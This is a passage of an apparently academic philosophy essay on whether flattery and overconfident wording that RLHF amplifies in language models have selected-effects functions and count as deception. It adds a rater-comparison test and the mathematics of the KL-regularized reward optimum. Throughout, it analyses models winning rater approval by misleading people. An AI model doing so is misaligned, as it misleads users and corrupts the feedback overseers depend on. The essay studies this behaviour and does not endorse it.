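Useless traits in animals decay because harmful mutations accumulate in them, but a phrase that neither gains nor loses reward has no comparable tendency to fade, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model holds it in place. If a useless phrase would hardly have decayed during the whole of RLHF, then by this measure the recent past extends back into pretraining, and the phrase keeps its old function. Griffiths's version also counts selection that would have acted if the mutation rate had not fallen below expectation. This helps with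 a compliment that has become universal, since raters would still have favoured it if the model had kept producing alternatives at the usual rate. It is less clear how often a model should be expected to produce alternatives, because developers can change the rate by adjusting how randomly it samples.

Vestigial traits were Griffiths's main reason for restricting function to recent selection. Biologists regard a vestige as a trait without a function, but selection nearly always favoured it once, so it still has its old function under a theory without a time limit. Language models could have vestiges too. Suppose a developer decides that "What a brilliant question" is irritating and runs a new round of training in which raters prefer answers without it. The phrase disappears from almost every reply but lingers in a few unusual contexts. The leftover phrase still has the function of winning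 approval on Millikan's theory, as Schwartz presents it, but has no function on the modern-history theory or on Schwartz's own account. Having no function seems the better description of a habit that the new training was meant to remove.

A later phase can also reward something else, such as the verifiable answers in OLMo 3's last phase. If a program checks only the final number, "The answer is definitely 12" and "The answer is probably 12" receive the same score. The phase may still change how often the model writes "definitely", because rewarded answers can contain the word, but it doesn't favor either wording for what it tells the reader. It might not affect compliments in everyday conversation at all. The last phase to train a model is therefore not always the last to train a given phrase, and phrases in the same model can have functions that date from different phases.

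The result would be different if the last phase rewarded "definitely" only when the model was very likely to be right. On the modern-history theory, the word's function in the model would then be to indicate good grounds, however often it had impressed raters earlier. On Millikan's theory, which has no time limit, the word would gain that function and keep its earlier ones. This is a strange answer, since the word would still have the function of impressing raters in a model that developers had successfully retrained.

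### Whether one network can undergo selection

A model is a single network, so if only populations undergo selection, it may seem that nothing in the network can have a selected-effects function.

Garson's examples suggest a reply, because they include selection within a single animal. A caged animal learning by trial and error might run, jump or pull a lever. Pulling the lever produces food, and the animal comes to pull it more often than it does anything else. The food explains why the behaviour persists, so the behaviour has the function of producing food. The population consists of the behaviours available to the animal. Garson notes that one lever pull may not really be a copy of an earlier one. It may be more accurate to say that the animal retains one disposition over another, which is part of the case for a theory that doesn't require reproduction.

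For a model, the corresponding population would be its possible answers, as in the mapping by Soubki and colleagues. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, support this by describing a formal connection between reinforcement learning and natural selection. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each possible response has a learning weight, and the chance of choosing a response is its share of the total weight. A success adds to the weight of the response that produced it. Suppose that opening with a compliment has weight 2 and answering directly has weight 6, so the model compliments the user 25% of the time. One successful compliment that adds 2 raises its share to 4 out of 10, or 40%. The same arithmetic describes natural selection if the weights are treated as numbers of individuals in a population and the additions as their offspring.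 A real language model doesn't store a separate weight for each response, so its training matches natural selection less closely.

It remains doubtful whether a set of possible answers counts as a population. Garson has to restrict what counts as one, because a theory that accepts mere persistence threatens to assign functions to almost everything. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, for example, but hardness is not a function of pebbles. Garson therefore requires members of a population to affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing, which pebbles mostly don't. Pierrick Bourrat has criticised how Garson extends the theory to things that merely persist, and the population requirement does look vulnerable. Pebbles knock against each other and shelter each other from the waves, so on some beaches they seem to meet it.

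Language models meet the requirement more clearly than pebbles do. A reply has only one opening, so a model that becomes more likely to begin with a compliment must become less likely to begin some other way, whereas a hard pebble can survive without taking anything from a soft one. The possible openings also compete for the same role, as a caged rat's possible behaviours do. This doesn't answer every criticism of Garson's theory, which is offered as an account of biological functions rather than those of artefacts. But anyone who accepts that reward can give a rat's lever pulling a function will find it hard to deny that a model's compliments can acquire one too, merely because there is only one model.

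### What philosophers say about functions acquired in training

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply selected-effects theories to a model's weights. On their account, the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss (a measure of how badly the model performs) during training. They consider the objection that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They reply that this difference is irrelevant because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of what it would be to miss it.

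Goldstein and Levinstein's account alone does not determine which phase fixes the function of a compliment, because pretraining and RLHF have different losses. Pretraining reduces the error in predicting text, while RLHF in effect treats a low reward as the error. Weights that help produce the compliment may have reduced both errors. On a theory of function that sets no limit on how far back in training to look, those weights would then have both functions, and Goldstein and Levinstein give no reason to prefer the later one.

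Grzankowski and colleagues argue that later training changes a language model's function, so they oppose the view that these models are just next-token predictors. They compare the change to that of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started to play with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and adapted it for play, adding colours and moulds, so it is now a toy. The manufacturer of WD-40 developed it to displace water from machine parts, but many people also use it to lubricate hinges and remove rust. Since the basic product seems to have changed little to suit these uses, Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still just a water displacer. They think RLHF makes language models more like Play-Doh, because it optimizes them for new purposes, such as satisfying users or being agreeable in tone.

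The argument is persuasive for the model as a whole, but it doesn't apply to every phrase the model uses. A manufacturer can redesign a product without changing every ingredient. The phrase "What a brilliant question" resembles Play-Doh if RLHF made it more frequent or moved it into replies where people would not have said it, and WD-40 if RLHF left it unchanged and users happen to enjoy it. This is close to the distinction Gould and Vrba made between adaptations and exaptations.

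The WD-40 verdict also conflicts with the modern-history theory. Suppose most people who buy WD-40 want to loosen hinges, and the manufacturer would stop making it without them. Loosening hinges would then explain the product's recent persistence, so on the modern-history theory it would be one of WD-40's functions, even though nobody had altered the formula. Similarly, suppose RLHF kept a compliment because raters liked it, and would have eliminated it if they had disliked it. On the same theory, the compliment has the function of winning approval, even if its wording and frequency never changed. Those who require re-optimization would say that the compliment has only acquired a new use. This disagreement matters in practice because a comparison of the base model with the tuned model would show no difference in the compliment, and only the record of rewards could show that approval had kept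 it there.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, doubts that RLHF changes much, because a tuned model still models the distribution of words in human language, with a slight skew. Shanahan's example is a politician whom half the public loves and half despises. A base model might complete a sentence about this politician with either extravagant praise or a crude insult. After RLHF with raters who favour neutrality, it might produce "a well-known politician". In effect, the tuned model produces the likely words that users and raters would approve of. This description includes both the old function, producing likely words, and the new one, winning approval, so it fits the view that RLHF adds a function better than the view that it replaces one.

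Shanahan also imagines training a model by RLHF alone. An astronomical number of raters with an immense amount of time could start from random strings of tokens, reward whatever looked meaningful, and eventually produce a model about as capable as an ordinary one. Shanahan concludes that the nature of the finished product matters more than the process that produced it, though the process matters too. If the imaginary model and an ordinary tuned model ended up with identical weights, they would give the same compliments to the same users. But on a selected-effects theory, the imaginary model's compliments would never have had the function of matching human text.

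Shanahan is right that this difference can be ignored when predicting what a model will do, since identical weights behave identically. But we can't learn from the finished model alone why it gives compliments, or whether an insincere compliment is a fault or what its training favoured. Garson thinks we need a historical notion of function to answer those questions. The history is also useful to someone who cares only about behaviour, because a developer who knows which reward produced a phrase has some idea of what to change to get rid of it.

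Other philosophers argue that RLHF gives outputs functions that concern the world beyond text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens. Developers often instruct raters to prefer honest or truthful answers. Which answers they choose then depends partly on facts about the world, and producing true statements becomes one of the model's ultimate functions. In a later blog post of the same name, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward one, but suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may need internal states that track the board. Predicting compliments doesn't obviously require anything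 similar, since no fixed rule makes a question brilliant.

Iwan Williams reaches a similar conclusion in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* In his hypothetical example, Poland's capital has moved from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has not spread and most people still write "Warsaw". A base model that answers "Warsaw" succeeds, because its task is to produce the probable word, while a model whose training rewarded correct answers fails if it says the same. Williams argues that RLHF can make this difference because it selects against false or incoherent answers based on what they mean.

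Neither argument requires the model to be accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to an animal that often flees from predators that aren't there. A false alarm does far less harm than a missed predator, so the animal's states can have the function of indicating predators while being wrong much of the time. In the same way, "The answer is definitely X" could have the function of telling the truth in a model that is often wrong, and the mistakes would be malfunctions.

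But the reward in RLHF depends on truth only through raters' judgement. Williams explains success with the example of a frog that snaps at small black flying things because they have usually been food. The frog succeeds only when it catches food. In RLHF, a high rating plays the part of the food. If raters can check whether an answer is correct, correct answers get high ratings, and a confident mistake is a failure. If they can't check, and they prefer "definitely" because it sounds knowledgeable, answers get high ratings for sounding knowledgeable. A confident mistake that convinces the rater is then a success, because it does what the wording was rewarded for before, even if the developer told raters to reward honesty. A single RLHF run can include both kinds of question, so "definitely" may acquire the function of accompanying true answers on topics that raters know well and of winning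 their confidence on topics that they don't.

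## When winning approval counts as deception

RLHF can make "The answer is definitely X" more common because the phrase wins approval, and on most theories of function, winning approval then becomes one of its functions. The phrase has a deceptive function only if it wins approval by misleading people. Correct spelling, for example, also wins raters' approval but doesn't mislead anyone.

Traditional definitions of deception require an intent to cause a false belief. Biologists and philosophers of biology instead define deception by payoffs or by function, because fireflies and orchids deceive without intending anything. These definitions can be applied to a language model without first settling whether it has intentions.

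### Signals, benefits and costs

The philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception for signalling games, simple mathematical models in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts on it. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) presents his definition as three conditions. Using a signal is deceptive if the signal carries misinformation, signals of its type systematically benefit the sender, and they systematically leave the receiver worse off.

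A signal m carries log₂(P(q|m)/P(q)) bits of information about a state q, where P(q) is the probability of q without the signal and P(q|m) is its probability given the signal. The signal carries misinformation if it makes the actual state less probable or some other state more probable. Suppose a model is right about hard questions 60% of the time, but 80% of the time when it says "definitely". When it says "definitely" and is wrong, the word lowers the probability of the actual state, a wrong answer, from 40% to 20%, so it carries log₂(0.2/0.4) = −1 bit of information about that state.

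Skyrms measures gains and losses against the best action for a receiver who knew the state. Suppose a rater who knew that an answer was wrong would give it 2 points, but the rater gives it 6 because it includes the word "definitely". If reward is the model's payoff, the model gains 4 points. The rater's loss is harder to identify. A contractor on an hourly wage loses nothing by overrating an answer, unless doing the job badly counts as a loss, while a user who acts on the answer may lose a good deal. The same difficulty arises when a model replies "What a brilliant question" to a dull one. The praise may misinform and earn reward, but the person who asked may lose nothing and may even gain some encouragement.

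The measure of misinformation can also miss misleading language produced by RLHF. Suppose training makes the model say "definitely" equally often whether it is right or wrong. The word then leaves the probability of a right answer at 60%, so it carries log₂(1), or zero, bits of information and no misinformation. Yet readers still take it as a sign of good grounds, and now they are always wrong to do so. Calculating the probabilities over everyone who says "definitely", instead of over this one model, would avoid the problem, but whether the word counts as misinformation would then depend on whose usage we include.

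Jonathan Birch's account, which treats deception as strategic exploitation, avoids the problem by using probabilities from the receiver's standpoint. On this account, a signal that a sender gives in state X is deceptive if four conditions hold:

1. The signal leads the receiver to do B.
2. It does so because B benefits receivers in some other state, X′, which the signal makes seem more probable, and not because B benefits the receiver in X.
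3. The signal is part of the sender's strategy.
4. Selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because receivers do B in X.

When a model says "The answer is definitely X" on poor grounds, the actual state is that its grounds are poor, the other state is that they are good, and B is the rater giving a high score. Giving definite answers high scores serves raters well when definite wording goes with good grounds. If RLHF kept the wording partly because raters also gave it high scores when the grounds were poor, Birch's conditions hold, no matter how often the model is right.

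The compliment fits less easily. The question is actually dull, and in the other state it is brilliant. If a user presses thumbs-up because praise is pleasant, their approval doesn't depend on the question seeming brilliant, so the second condition fails. The condition may hold if the user presses thumbs-up because the assistant seems to be a good judge of questions.

### Misleading as a function

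Artiga and Paternotte think that a definition of deception should not mention who gains or loses. People tell white lies that help the listener, and in one study a fair number of participants told lies that left them slightly worse off and helped someone else more. They also discuss Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, Yeroen deceived him, although nobody knows whether Nikkie lost anything by holding back.

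Under their own definition, a state is deceptive if (1) its function is to cause misinformation or to keep someone from acquiring a piece of information, and (2) it does lead to misinformation. "Function" is used here in the selected-effects sense, although a person's intention can also give a statement a function. The first condition separates deception from error. A capuchin monkey that wrongly thinks a predator is near may give an alarm call and mislead the group. The call is a mistake, because alarm calls exist because they were right about predators often enough. Likewise, a base model may attach "definitely" to a false answer, but pretraining did not favour the word for misleading anyone.

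This account suits co-opted phrases well, because Artiga and Paternotte hold that deceptive signals build on signals that already had a meaning. They imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. They would call this a collective error, since the misuse did not spread because of its effect. On their definition, it would become deception only after selection had favoured it for misleading. Similarly, misuse of an existing phrase would become deception only after RLHF had selected the phrase for its new, misleading effect.

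They also consider the objection that deceptive traits can't last long enough to acquire functions, because deceivers and their victims are in an arms race. They reply that exaptations such as feathers owe their present functions to comparatively recent selection, and adopt Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory. Their reply leaves open how long the selection must last, so it is compatible with a single RLHF run creating a deceptive function but doesn't show that one can.

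The arms race may also be weaker in RLHF than in nature. Godfrey-Smith has argued that selection acts against deception once it becomes common enough. Raters could similarly grow tired of "definitely" and start to discount it. But a reward model doesn't change with exposure, so it keeps rewarding the word until developers collect new ratings and retrain it.

A later paper, *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023), treats deception as a kind of copying. A trait deceptively mimics a trait of some original if it has the function of causing the same representation in the receiver as the original would, but with false content, and it does this by being a partial copy of the original. A stick insect is a partial copy of a branch, and a bird that sees it represents a branch where there is none. A lie is a partial copy of what an honest speaker would say, even if nobody has said that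 sentence before.

This definition seems to fit language models well, because they learn by copying. When a model with poor grounds says "The answer is definitely X", it produces a partial copy of what someone who knew the answer would say. "What a brilliant question" after a dull question is a partial copy of sincere admiration. But copying alone doesn't make a phrase deceptive. Monarch and viceroy butterflies resemble each other and both taste bad, so a bird that has learned to avoid one benefits from avoiding the other. Artiga and Paternotte count this as mimicry without deception. Similarly, a model doesn't deceive when it copies an expert's "definitely" and has good grounds for its answer.

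The later definition also drops the clause about keeping someone from acquiring information, because hiding a truth is not the same as causing a false belief. A model that writes "The answer is X" when an honest speaker would write "The answer is probably X" hides its uncertainty. Under the later definition, it deceives only if the reader comes to believe, or continues to believe, something false, such as that the model is sure. If the model writes "The answer is definitely X", it claims to be sure explicitly. Sustaining an existing false belief also counts as deception, so a compliment can deceive even a user who already wrongly thought their question was brilliant.

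### A behaviour's result and its function

A phrase that wins approval by misleading has two effects, which *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (Krstić, 2025) calls the result and the function. On this account, an organism deceives through a behaviour in a given context when the behaviour brings about a result by misleading, has misleading as its function in that context, and contributes to someone's being wrong because of that function. For example, western hognose snakes roll over and play dead when a predator threatens them. The function is to mislead the predator, and the result is that it leaves. Similarly, the heart's function is to beat, and the result is that blood circulates. A swindler who sells a false investment lies as a means of getting money.

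The female *Photuris* firefly, which lures males with a copied mating flash, shows why the distinction matters. She doesn't need to know that the male has mistaken her for a mate, and she might understand the flash simply as a way to get food. But the flash brings food only by misleading the male, and that explains why females of her kind keep giving it. She can therefore deceive without intending to.

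Another of Krstić's examples is a job candidate who has spent years looking for an academic post and has lost faith in their own research. The candidate follows common advice not to "be yourself" and acts like a calm professional with a well-organised research programme. The candidate wants the job and may never think about giving the committee false beliefs. But committees rarely hire people who seem desperate, so the performance works by misleading them, and that is its function whatever the candidate has in mind.

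An interview committee can end up with false beliefs even when everyone knows that candidates perform, because it may not know which parts of an interview are exaggerated. Poker players likewise expect bluffs and still fall for them. Users who have heard that chatbots flatter people still can't tell whether a particular compliment is deserved. Some candidates foresee that their performance will mislead, and so in a sense intend it, but others simply follow advice that seems to work.

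A model after RLHF resembles the second kind of candidate, because its training has kept whatever raters liked. The result is approval, but a phrase's function is to mislead only if it wins approval by misleading. Suppose the committee knows that the candidate is desperate and admires someone who can stay composed anyway. The same performance then wins the job without misleading anyone. Similarly, raters may like "The answer is definitely X" because they are tired of reading hedges, or "What a brilliant question" because they like a friendly tone.

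In this terminology, winning approval is not a function of the phrase. Krstić follows philosophers who identify a trait's function with its nearest relevant effect, so the heart's function is beating, not any later effect of beating. Marc Artiga, Peter Schulte and Nir Fresco argue that some functions are later effects. On their view, a compliment could have the function of winning approval as well as that of misleading. The dispute doesn't affect whether the compliment deceives, because both sides can ask whether it wins approval by misleading.

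Krstić also ties functions to contexts. Kitui, a low-ranking vervet monkey, gave false leopard alarms when a strange male was trying to join his group. The other monkeys fled into the trees, and the stranger stayed out. The same call warns of a leopard in one context and misleads in another. Similarly, "definitely" in a model's answer could have the function of misleading raters only on questions they can't check.

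A last example shows how hard it can be to tell how a behaviour gets its result. Some women in Renaissance Venice dilated their pupils with belladonna extract because people thought large pupils beautiful. Krstić cites research suggesting that large pupils attract because they make a person seem sexually interested. If so, the extract worked by creating a false impression, although neither the women nor their admirers knew it. Raters may also misunderstand their own preferences, praising a definite answer as better written when they actually prefer it because the wording made it seem more likely to be true.

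### Comparing ordinary raters with informed ones

These definitions suggest a test that doesn't rely on raters' explanations, although none of these philosophers proposes it. If a phrase wins approval by misleading raters, it should win less approval from raters who know the truth. One group of raters would score answers with and without the phrase as usual. A similar group would score the same answers after learning whether each answer is correct or how good the question is. In each group, the phrase's advantage is the average score with it minus the average score without it.

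Suppose "What a brilliant question" gives a response to a dull question an advantage of 1.0 point among ordinary raters, but only 0.7 among raters who know the question is dull. The compliment can't mislead the second group about the question, so 0.7 of the advantage must come from something else, such as friendliness. The other 0.3 comes from misleading the ordinary raters.

Approval gained by misleading raters can decide what training selects even when it is a minor share of the total. Suppose the model could instead open with "Happy to help with this", which has an advantage of 0.8 among both ordinary and informed raters. Ordinary raters then favour the compliment by 0.2, while informed raters favour the plainer opening by 0.1. RLHF with ordinary raters would select the compliment because of the 0.3 it gained by misleading them, although most of its approval came from being friendly.

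Researchers should consider "definitely" separately for correct and wrong answers. The next example, which also uses invented numbers, assumes that the model is right 75% of the time and that ordinary raters can't tell when it is right.

| Answers | Advantage of "definitely" with ordinary raters | With informed raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (75%) | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Wrong (25%) | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
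| All | 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.225 |

Averaged across correct and wrong answers, misleading raters seems to account for a little over a quarter of the advantage of saying "definitely". On wrong answers, it accounts for more than all of the advantage, since informed raters penalise the word there. This doesn't show in the average because informed raters like "definitely" slightly more than ordinary raters do when the answer is correct. The separate figures would also matter for training, because if the model can partly tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, informed raters would teach it to drop the word from those answers, while ordinary raters would teach it to keep it.

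The closest published work to this test is Tarsney's (2024) definition of deception in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. Under this definition, a statement by an AI system is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Tarsney wants researchers to be able to put people in these conditions and find out what they then believe. The informed group in the test roughly meets these conditions. But Tarsney's definition concerns a statement's effect on beliefs, whether or not anyone rewarded the statement, while the comparison of raters measures how much of the reward depended on that effect.

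The test can overestimate or underestimate how much approval comes from misleading raters. Raters who learn that a question is dull may resent a compliment on it as insincere and mark the answer down, which would inflate the estimate. Some impressions also persist after raters have the correct information. If "definitely" still makes an answer feel reliable to a rater who knows it is wrong, the estimate will be too low. Researchers would also need to show that training acted on the raters' preference.

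### Compliments that nobody believes, and white lies

If a user knows their question was ordinary but enjoys the model's compliment and presses thumbs-up anyway, the compliment hasn't misled them about the question. If compliments usually win approval this way, misleading people about their questions is not their function, and they are no more deceptive than "Dear" at the start of a letter to a stranger. They may still be a bad habit, since they waste time and make later praise worthless.

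A user who disbelieves the compliment may still draw a false conclusion from it. They may take it as a sign that the assistant has formed an opinion of the question, or that it is on their side and can be trusted with the next answer. Telling raters only how good the question was would miss these effects, so researchers could also tell them that the assistant opens 95% of its replies with such praise. If the compliment's advantage then fell from 0.7 to 0.4, a false impression of the assistant would account for another 0.3. The remaining 0.4 would count as harmless enjoyment only if the compliment misled raters about nothing else.

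White lies cause false beliefs, but those beliefs can help the people who hold them. An anxious student who hears "What a brilliant question" may wrongly believe it and work harder as a result. On Skyrms's definition this isn't deception, because the student loses nothing. Artiga and Paternotte would call it deception if its function was to mislead, and Krstić's account implies the same. They seem right, since a lie that helps someone is still a lie. Whether such deception is wrong is a separate question.

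Tarsney notes that people accept mild untruths from each other, such as a teacher's claim to be confident that a student can master the material, and have come to expect and adjust for them. Tarsney still argues for stricter standards for AI systems, because they can produce misleading text on a far larger scale and may become much better than people at misleading without saying anything plainly false. On this argument, an assistant should not say "What a brilliant question" to encourage someone unless the praise would stand up to an informed look at the question.

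### Raters and users

When users supply the feedback by pressing thumbs-up, the people misled by the phrase are also the ones whose approval trains the model. When paid contractors supply it, they rate the phrase and other people read it later. The reward model adds a step, but if it rewards "definitely" because the word misled raters in earlier comparisons, misleading raters still indirectly explains why the phrase persists.

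Selection favoured playing dead in hognose snakes because it deterred predators, but it can also mislead an animal that was no threat. Krstić counts that as deception too, because the display's function is to mislead in a certain context rather than to mislead a particular audience. By the same reasoning, a model's "definitely" could deceive a user who had no part in the training.

This holds only if the user's situation belongs to the same context. Playing dead can have the function of misleading in front of a bear but not in a play. A model responds to the text of a conversation, and a user's question can look exactly like a contractor's, so there is usually little reason to treat the two as different contexts. The main exception is a difference in knowledge. Suppose the phrase acquired its function on medical questions that contractors couldn't check, and a doctor then asks one. If the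 doctor sees that the answer is wrong, the phrase still has the function of misleading but fails to perform it. On both Artiga and Paternotte's definition and Krstić's, no deception has taken place, only something like an attempt at it.

Definitions based on payoffs are harder to apply to language models. A released model whose weights don't change gets no reward when it misleads a user, so the sender no longer benefits in the sense that applied during training. The developer's income from satisfied customers could count as the benefit, but then the developer benefits rather than the sender. Birch's account avoids this difficulty because it refers to the past selection that maintained the strategy.

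The comparison of raters can't detect white lies. Suppose a contractor knows that a user's question is dull but gives "What a brilliant question" a high score, thinking it will make the user feel better. Informing the contractor changes nothing, because the contractor already knows the question is dull, so the compliment's advantage stays at 1.0. Yet the compliment earned its score partly because the contractor expected it to give the user a false belief. Training on such scores would select the compliment for misleading users, even though it misled no rater. To detect this, researchers would have to ask the informed raters what they expect the user to believe.

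### Whether deception requires goals or beliefs

Many people will still hesitate to call a phrase deceptive when the system producing it neither wants anything nor knows better. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by Boyuan Chen and Jiaming Ji, tries to avoid the question by defining deception without reference to intentions. It classifies a signal as deceptive if the receiver's response actually or potentially benefits the system, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the system's own. The last condition still requires the system to have a belief.

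The survey also distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false or nonsensical content and gains nothing from anyone's response. A model trained with RLHF can do both in one sentence. In "The answer is definitely X", the false answer X may be a hallucination, while "definitely" is there because it persuaded raters, and it deceives the reader about how far to trust the answer.

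Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, counts a system as capable of deception only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. A system has a goal, in Dung's thin sense, if describing it that way helps to explain and predict what it does. Systems that pass this test differ in degree along five dimensions, including how skilful they are and how much they know about their situation. A model that reliably flatters people into approving of its answers could pass this test without having any inner plan.

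Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* finds definitions like Tarsney's and Dung's too broad. In one example, a model has read forum posts claiming that a seahorse emoji exists, and has come to represent the claim as true. When a user asks for a source, the model links to one of the posts and convinces the user. Tarsney's definition counts the model's statement as deceptive because a fully informed user would not believe it. Dung's minimal condition also seems to count it as deception if the model has the goal of satisfying users. But the model has passed on its own mistake, as a person might.

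Thormann therefore defines strategic deception by internal states that work like beliefs and desires, without assuming that the system has a mind. A belief-like state and a desire-like state must together cause behaviour that tends to achieve the desired result if the belief is true, and they must be able to combine with other such states to produce different behaviour. Even a thermostat has such states, though only about temperature. To deceive strategically, a system must also represent the claim as false, want the other party to believe it, and represent its own behaviour as a way to make that happen.

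Most flattery may not count as deception under this definition. Thormann compares sycophancy to an opossum feigning death as a fear response. A model may have learned to agree with users because contradicting them led to low scores, without representing what users would come to believe. Thormann argues that a system capable of strategic deception is more dangerous because it can adapt to what a particular person knows and would fall for. That seems right, and it is a good reason to have a separate word for strategic deception.

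It is a weaker reason to deny that simpler systems deceive. The seahorse example is a problem for definitions based only on a statement's effects or usefulness, but not for Artiga and Paternotte's definition. Under theirs, the false claim is an error, because it came from forum posts and nothing selected it for misleading anyone. Providing a link might count as deception if raters had rewarded links because they made false answers convincing. Thormann, who uses the same historical notion of function for belief-like states, allows that the seahorse answer may be deceptive in a minimal sense.

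Functionalists can also point out that the firefly would fail Thormann's test if her flash is a fixed response, even though the male still gets eaten. Tarsney similarly argues, on practical grounds, that a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous regardless of what goes on inside it. Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, also describes misleading outputs without appeal to mental states, but requires that a more transparent alternative was available. A model that says "definitely" nearly always has such an alternative, since it could have said "probably".

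The two approaches call for different evidence. Comparing ordinary and informed raters could show that a phrase won approval partly because it misled raters, but not that the model represented anyone's beliefs. To test for that, Thormann suggests checking whether the model, as it finishes a deceptive answer, represents the reader acquiring a false belief, and then disrupting that representation to see whether the model gets worse at deceiving. Earlier experiments found that models represent the beliefs of characters in stories, but researchers have not yet shown that such representations cause deceptive answers.

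The approaches can also lead to different conclusions about the same compliment. Thormann mentions that a model trained to satisfy users might develop a useful but false belief-like state that each user's ideas are works of genius. When such a model says "What a brilliant question", it represents the compliment as true, so it is not deceiving strategically. But if RLHF favoured the compliment because it gave users too high an opinion of their questions, the compliment's function is still to mislead them.

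## What optimizing a reward selects, in formal terms

Raters may approve of "The answer is definitely X" because it misleads them, but their approval makes the phrase more common only once training uses it to update the model. The two steps of RLHF, fitting a reward model and training against it, have simple mathematical descriptions, so we can calculate how much more common a phrase should become.

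### From raters' choices to a reward

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It gives every answer y a score r(y), and the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))),

where exp(r) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer with a one-point advantage wins about 73% of the time. The formula also works backwards. If raters choose the flattering one of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, its advantage is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. (All logarithms in this section are natural ones.) Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible.

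Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective for the second step. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and p(y) for the probability after RLHF. Training tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)),

with both averages taken over the new model's answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from the starting model. The number β sets the price of moving. The starting model is usually the product of SFT rather than the base model, so SFT may already have made a phrase more or less common.

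### The optimum

For a single prompt, the objective is the sum over all answers of p(y) × [r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y))]. Since r(y) equals β log(exp(r(y)/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into −β times the sum of p(y) × log[p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. The products p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

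p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p*. Training can't change β log Z. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and p* are identical, so p* maximizes the objective. The probability p* gives each answer is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers open with "What a brilliant question", that these answers score 1 point more than the rest, and that β is 0.5. The odds of a flattering opening start at 1 to 9. RLHF multiplies them by e², about 7.39, so they become 7.39 to 9 and the share of flattering openings rises to about 45%. If the other answers score 0, the objective is 0.25 at this share. It would be 0.10 if the model had not changed, and −0.15 if the model flattered every time, because the penalty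 would then exceed the reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best model gives only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. How common a phrase was in the starting model then doesn't affect the ideal result, provided the model could produce it at all.

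The outcome is very sensitive to β. In direct preference optimization, which has the same objective, Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarization task. The table shows the ideal share of a phrase with a one-point advantage.

| Starting share | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 99.96% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 7 in a million | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

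Because only the ratio of reward to β matters, a slight preference of 55% to 45% would also raise the phrase's probability from 10% to about 45% if β were 0.1.

### Why familiar phrases have the advantage

A phrase with zero probability in the base model keeps zero probability after training, because no multiplier can raise it. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) concludes from this that RLHF amplifies what a base model can already do and creates nothing entirely new. The mathematics is right, but language models normally give every string of tokens some probability, however small, so zeros hardly ever occur. The formula therefore allows new behavior, though a phrase the base model is very unlikely to produce needs a very large multiplier to become common.

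Suppose the starting model writes "What a brilliant question" in one answer in ten and "Your question outshines the morning star" in one in a million, and raters like the two equally. RLHF multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the common compliment remains 100,000 times as frequent. With β at 0.5, the rare one would need an extra reward of 0.5 × log(100,000), or about 5.8 points, to become equally frequent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would have to prefer it to the common one 99.7% of the time. Few phrases are that much more pleasing than an ordinary compliment, which is the formal reason to expect RLHF to co-opt existing flattery instead of producing new kinds.

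### How very rare forms can still spread

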